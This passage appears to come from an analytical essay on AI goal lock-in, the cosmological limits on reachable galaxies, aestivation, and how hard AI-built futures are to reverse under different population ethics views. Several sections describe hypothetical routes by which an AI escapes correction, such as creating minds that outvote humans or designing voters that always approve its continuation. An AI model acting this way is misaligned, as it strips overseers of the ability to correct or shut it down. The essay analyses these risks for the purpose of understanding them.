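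A human dictator might give up power or change their mind, although MacAskill notes that someone with absolute power never has to listen to an opposing argument. An AI with a fixed axiology would have no reason to act on such an argument even if it did listen. Unless its designers left it uncertain about its goal, a correction would have to come from people who could still switch it off, or from a rival strong enough to defeat it.

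### Resources that are out of reach

Light that leaves Earth today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away, because the space between is expanding too fast. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, less than 5% of those we can see. *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) also puts the boundary at a redshift of about 1.8, as Ord does, and adds that most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field have already crossed it.

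About three more galaxies cross it each year. The share that an AI would lose by setting out later is as follows:

| Delay before setting out | Reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | About 0.02% |
| 100 million years | About 2% |
| 1 billion years | About 20% |
| 10 billion years | About 80% |
| 150 billion years | All but 55 |

The percentages are much the same for ships with any top speed between 2% of the speed of light and the speed of light. But at a tenth of the speed of light, an AI could reach only a thousandth as much matter as it could at the speed of light.

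We can also use the table to work out how long after launch an AI could still recall its probes. Suppose the probes leave today at nearly the speed of light, and the AI at home changes its goal a billion years later. A message could still reach about 80% of the galaxies they settle, but the probes in the other 20% would go on pursuing the old goal. Probes travelling at 80% of the speed of light could settle only about half as much space, but for more than three billion years a message sent from home could still reach all of it.

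A message is useful only if the settlement obeys it and still has resources when the message arrives. The AI at home often couldn't find out whether these conditions were met. As Ord points out, nothing sent more than half the distance to the boundary of the reachable region can ever return or report back, and seven-eighths of the reachable volume is beyond that halfway point.

The commitment could also come very early. MacAskill thinks minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy outside it. An AI with a working Dyson sphere could therefore launch them in an afternoon, and no later government could fully reverse that.

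All of this assumes the standard cosmological model, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Ord says there is some evidence against this model, and that the limits may not apply if a model without acceleration replaces it.

### Whether it pays to wait for a colder universe

Once an AI has used energy to run a mind, only waste heat is left, and nobody can run a second mind on it. Energy that nobody has used yet may become more valuable with time. The Landauer limit on the energy for erasing one bit is

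E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. Space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero and is getting colder as it expands. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that it will approach a final temperature of about 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees in 1.4 trillion years. A joule would then pay for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it does today. At that rate, the mass of the Earth, converted into energy, could power more computation than burning the whole observable universe could now.

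They call sleeping until then *aestivation*, the summer equivalent of hibernation, and propose it as a reason why we see no aliens. A more practical time to wake up would be in about 270 billion years, when the temperature reaches 10⁻⁸ degrees. After that, quantum effects rather than heat would cause most errors in stored data. The gain by then would be roughly 300-million-fold. But an AI that had stayed at home would have lost all but 55 of 20 billion galaxies, a reduction of about 360-million-fold, which would roughly cancel the gain. Sandberg and colleagues avoid this loss by assuming that a civilisation expands before it sleeps.

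Stars would go on shining in the meantime, and an AI that could run minds only on starlight would lose that light permanently. The loss would make little difference to an AI that could convert matter directly into energy, because stars turn so little of their mass into light.

*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) is one criticism of the argument for sleeping. A weak point of the argument is the assumption that energy is the resource an AI has to save. Sandberg and colleagues mention that a computer can also erase a bit by using up order instead of energy, for example by disordering a collection of aligned atomic spins. The amount of order used doesn't fall as space gets colder. They assume that making a store of order would take work unless nature already provides one. If nature provides plenty, an AI would gain much less by waiting.

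An AI that slept before claiming its galaxies could also wake to find them occupied. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, finds that almost any rival we could plausibly detect would limit our own expansion to some extent, because it would have started first.

*Life, The Universe, and Nothing* gives a different reason to doubt that a finite store of energy could be made to last for ever. It concludes that eternal life made of matter is implausible in any universe, though the limits it discusses are at least 10⁵⁰ years away. That counts against living for ever but not against waiting for a large, finite gain. Sandberg and colleagues accept that a civilisation with finite resources can erase only a finite number of bits.

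If aestivation works, an AI with the total view would have its own reason to leave nearly all its resources unused for about twenty times the present age of the universe. This delay would offer little opportunity to reconsider, because the AI would guard the resources throughout, so nobody else could use them, and it would still have the same goal when it woke up.

### The dead and the newly made

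An AI can replace people who have died, but it can't give the dead back the years they lost. If someone had stored a complete scan of a person's brain, the AI could run a copy, though asking whether the copy was the same person would raise the problem of Thornley's duplicate Tutankhamun. For people who died without a scan, the information needed to make a copy is gone. On the total view, a replacement with the same welfare fully makes up for the death, while on a person-affecting view it doesn't make up for the death at all.

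New minds create the opposite difficulty, since a correction would have to either end them or let them keep the resources. Suppose an AI with the total view has made its 5,000 minds at level 10, and people regain control when each mind is halfway through its life. Shutting the minds down would free the remaining half of the budget, 500,000 units of resources, but it would also eliminate the 25,000 units of welfare they would otherwise have had.

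Before the AI made these minds, a presentist had no reason to want them, but now that they are alive, they count as much as anyone else. A presentist could therefore consistently oppose creating the minds and later defend them. This makes an AI that acts first very hard to correct. Even if its overseers were presentists who had never approved the project, their own ethics would require keeping the minds running once they existed.

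People could end such a project more gently by letting the present minds finish their lives and making no more, which would use up the rest of the budget in the model. If the minds could live indefinitely, they would have a claim on resources for as long as there were any. People could also pause the minds and store them. A paused mind still needs a very small amount of energy because, as Sandberg and colleagues point out, stored data decays and correcting errors produces heat. Storage postpones the decision, and a mind loses nothing if somebody eventually restarts it.

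Asking the minds whether the project should continue wouldn't settle the question. MacAskill expects that the citizens of a future dictatorship would probably support it, because its rulers would have designed them to. Similarly, the AI could make 5,000 minds that all wanted the project to continue. Their agreement would be no evidence that the project was a good idea, but they would still want to live, and ending them would frustrate that wish. The AI could just as easily make minds that didn't care whether they lived. Most people wouldn't think this made it acceptable to switch off a happy mind, so the minds' claim to go on living can't depend only on preferences that somebody else chose for them.

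If each mind also had a vote, the 5,000 would outvote ten humans on every question about who got the resources, so the humans would lose control without anyone breaking a rule.

### What each view builds

The table shows the population each view leads to with the usual budget of 1,000,000 units and the cost curve 100 + w². Each case starts from an empty universe unless the table lists existing people or earlier lives.

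| View | What the AI builds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 5,000 minds at level 10 | Many small minds |
| Saturation (on the nine-cell grid) | 5,000 minds at level 10, of four kinds | Many small minds |
| Average, with no earlier lives | 1 mind at level 999.95 | One giant mind |
| Average, with a million earlier lives at an average of 10 | 1,461 minds at level 24.2 | Fewer well-off minds |
| Critical-level, with a level of 10 | 1,464 minds at level 24.1 | Fewer well-off minds |
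| The same, if no life can exceed level 8 | Nobody | Empty cosmos |
| Critical-range, from 0 to 10 | Anything from 1,464 minds at 24.1 to 5,000 at 10, depending on the default rule | Many small or fewer well-off minds |
| Presentism, with ten people alive | The ten at level 316 | Existing people only |
| Procreation asymmetry without offsetting, with ten people alive | The ten at level 316 | Existing people only |
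| 99% credence in presentism and 1% in the total view, with ten people alive | The ten at level 316 | Existing people only |
| Meacham's harm-based view | Nobody, or 1 mind at level 999.95 | Empty cosmos or one giant mind |
| Negative utilitarianism | Nobody, and it may end any lives that already exist | Empty cosmos |

With a different cost curve, the total view could instead lead to far more and smaller minds, or to one giant mind.

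### Undoing each outcome

Goal lock-in could protect any of these outcomes equally well. If it fails and someone with other values takes control halfway through, the remaining obstacles to undoing what has been built differ a good deal from one outcome to another.

The **many small minds** outcome gives a reformer the most individuals to consider, and it may also be the easiest to pause. If the 5,000 minds were exact copies in the same state, one stored file could restart them all. Once their experiences had diverged, each would need its own file. A new controller with the total view would have no reason to end them, because spending the remaining half of the budget on new minds would produce no more welfare than spending it on the old ones.

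**One giant mind.** Undoing this future would mean ending only one individual. It has 500 units of welfare to come, while the resources it would use could support 2,500 minds at level 10, with 25,000 units in total. A controller with the total view would therefore end it, and a presentist would keep it. The mind's size could also make it hard to stop. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a message would take 326 million years to cross a civilisation as large as a supercluster, so a decision to stop a mind on that scale would take a very long time to reach all of it. It would also be hard to stop if it were the AI in control.

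**Fewer well-off minds.** The 1,464 minds have about 17,700 units of welfare to come, and new minds at level 10 could get about 7,300 more from the same resources. A controller with the total view would end all 1,464 for that gain. Someone who thinks this is obviously wrong has a reason to prevent such a controller from taking over, even if they think the original AI made too few minds.

**Existing people only.** Nobody has to die for this outcome, and there are no new minds with claims of their own. If no life can go above level 8, nearly all the budget remains available. The ten are still alive and can change their minds, which makes this the easiest of the futures with people in them to correct. The danger is that they won't. MacAskill points out that death has always prevented any one set of values from lasting, and that people who never die could hold power, with their current values,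 for the whole of the future. They might also edit their own preferences so that no argument could persuade them, and an AI that gives existing people everything they want would probably help them do it.

**An empty cosmos.** Undoing this future would not require ending any new minds, and most of the resources would still be there. Whether anyone could undo it depends on how the cosmos came to be empty.

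### Whether creating nobody keeps options open

Creating nobody can look like the cautious choice, because an AI can fill an empty galaxy later but can't undo the fact that someone has lived.

Suppose designers think there is a 90% chance that filling the model's universe would be worth 50,000 and a 10% chance that it would be equally bad. They expect that a period of reflection would tell them which. Creating the minds at once has an expected value of 40,000. Waiting is worth 45,000 multiplied by the chance that, when the reflection is over, somebody is able and willing to act on it. So waiting is better only if that chance is above about 89%. If the designers thought good and bad were equally likely, creating the minds at once would have an expected value of zero, and waiting would be better however small the chance. (The example ignores the galaxies lost in the meantime, and assumes that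 the two possibilities share a scale of value and that nobody could stop the project once it had begun.)

The argument for caution therefore depends on people and their descendants surviving and remaining able to reach the resources. If the AI simply declines to make minds itself, they can still have children, build other AIs or persuade the designers to think again.

If the AI also prevents everyone else from creating minds, it closes the same options as an AI that fills the cosmos. MacAskill of Forethought thinks that if humans die out but most other mammals survive, another species will more likely than not eventually build a civilisation. Even if none does, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens will one day settle our part of the universe. On those figures, the chance that the region stays empty by itself is at most about one in four. An AI that wanted it to stay empty would have to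 watch the Earth for hundreds of millions of years and keep aliens out.

New species or aliens would end the emptiness, but they wouldn't be reconsidering anyone's decision. They would have their own values and might do things that both the designers and the AI would have thought terrible. MacAskill treats the difference between their civilisation and ours as the main thing at stake in human extinction.

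The options also close if the last people die, even if nobody is preventing change. Human beings last much less time than galaxies, so if everyone stopped having children, there would be only a few decades to change course, unless somebody kept frozen embryos and machines that could bring them to term. A presentist AI could end up in charge of a universe with nobody whose welfare it counts. It would have no objection to new people, but no reason to create any.

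So the option value of an otherwise empty cosmos comes from the people in a small corner of it. An AI that wanted to preserve that value would have to keep alive a society large and free enough to disagree with it, and give that society real control over the resources. An AI whose V consisted only of "create no one" wouldn't do either.

### What each view counts as a loss

On the total view, the irreversible loss is the lives that could have been lived but never are. If a billion years pass with nobody alive, no later happiness can make up for it if the resources could have supported happy lives in both periods. Presentism gives no weight to those unlived lives and counts the deaths of existing people in full.

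On the average and critical-level views, lives that have already been lived can be a permanent loss, a point most discussions of reversibility leave out. Suppose that an AI with the total view spends half the model's budget on 2,500 minds at level 10, and that a successor with the average view takes over once their lives have ended. The best the successor can do with the other half is to make 500 minds at level 30, which raises the average to 13.3. That is about 1% of the 999.95 it would have reached if it had been in charge from the start.

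The reverse case is much less serious. If the AI with the average view uses its half to make one mind at level 707, a successor with the total view can still make 2,500 minds at level 10. Total welfare is then about 25,700, just over half the maximum.

The outcome can be even worse on a critical-level view than on the average view. If the overhead is 1 unit, an AI with the total view can make 250,000 minds at level 1 with half the resources. With a critical level of 10, each of those lives counts as a loss of 9, for a total of −2,250,000. A successor can add at most about 12,500 with the remaining resources, so it could not make up the loss, and ending the lives early would have made the total lower still.

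The same is true of past misery under the procreation asymmetry without offsetting, since no amount of later happiness cancels it. Under the saturation view, more can be made up for later, but the disappearance of a kind of experience would be a loss if nobody could ever produce it again. An AI could guard against that quite easily by keeping enough information to create minds capable of that experience later.

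So no policy is reversible on every view. Making minds now could do permanent damage on the average, critical-level and asymmetric views, and waiting does permanent damage on the total view and possibly on presentism. The amounts of damage are very different, though.

### The price of waiting

Each year of delay shrinks the reachable universe by about one part in 5 billion. If the future could hold the 10⁵⁸ lives in Bostrom's estimate, that is about 2 × 10⁴⁸ lives a year. But Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that this is no reason to rush, because what matters is the proportion of our potential we lose, which is tiny. On the total view, a year of thought is worthwhile if it raises the expected value of the result by more than one part in 5 billion. An AI that waited a million years would lose about 0.02% of the reachable universe.

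Other dangers during the wait matter more than the galaxies lost by waiting. Even a one-in-a-million chance each year of losing everything to an accident or a rival would outweigh that year's lost galaxies by 5,000 to one. On the total view, waiting a million years is therefore justified only if the risk stays very low throughout.

Delay matters far more on a person-affecting view. Some 62 million people die each year, roughly one in 130 of those alive. If the AI could have prevented those deaths, a year's delay loses about 40 million times as large a share of what matters on this view as on the total view. After a century of delay, nearly everyone now alive would be dead, while 99.999998% of the galaxies would still be within reach.

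These losses come from delaying different things. Existing people need medicine, safety and a tiny fraction of one star's energy. The galaxies matter mainly on views that value creating new minds. An AI that helped living people at once and postponed creating new minds would avoid most of the loss on a person-affecting view and lose almost nothing on the total view. This plan would not help before such an AI exists, because until then every year of safety research also delays the medicine.

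On the average view, waiting lowers the best achievable average more through the lives that begin in the meantime than through the galaxies lost. On the low estimate that Tarsney and Thomas use, about 10¹⁰ wild mammals are born each year, which adds one part in 66 million to the number that have ever lived. With the model's cost curve and a background average of zero, these births lower the best achievable average about 75 times as much as the loss of galaxies over the same year. Both effects are negligible, and the births matter even less if distant aliens make the background population far larger.

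A few views would give an AI other reasons to hurry. If no life can exceed level 8, an AI with a critical level of 10 doesn't care about lost galaxies, but it counts every birth as a loss and wants to prevent births as soon as possible. An AI that minimises suffering would want to stop it everywhere without delay. On these views, waiting is bad because it lets life on Earth go on as usual, which most people would regard as the purpose of waiting.

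An AI could avoid even the loss of galaxies by claiming them before deciding how to use them. MacAskill imagines spacecraft that build radio telescopes on arrival and listen for further instructions. But whoever sends the spacecraft decides who holds the territory, and if stars are easy to defend, that decision may be permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests, as one possibility, an explicit temporary ban on settling or acquiring resources in space. On Ord's figures, a thousand-year ban would lose about one part in 5 million of the reachable galaxies.

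*Beyond Existential Risk* also suggests that major laws and treaties should lapse unless people renew them. Designers could apply the same idea to an AI by requiring it to stop every century unless people voted to let it continue. An AI that maximised V would have a strong incentive to influence that vote, and if it could design minds, it could create voters who always said yes. The rule would have to specify in advance who could vote and prevent the AI from adding voters.

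Somebody would also have to enforce the waiting, and an institution strong enough to keep everyone out of space for a thousand years might be strong enough to keep itself in power for much longer. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers a similar case, in which a world government would remove a 1% risk of human extinction but its authoritarian control would make civilisation 5% worse at every later time. The expected value is 99% of the value of a safe and free future without the government, and 95% with it. If a ban on settlement also made civilisation 5% worse, that would be a greater loss than the galaxies that would become unreachable during 200 million years of waiting.
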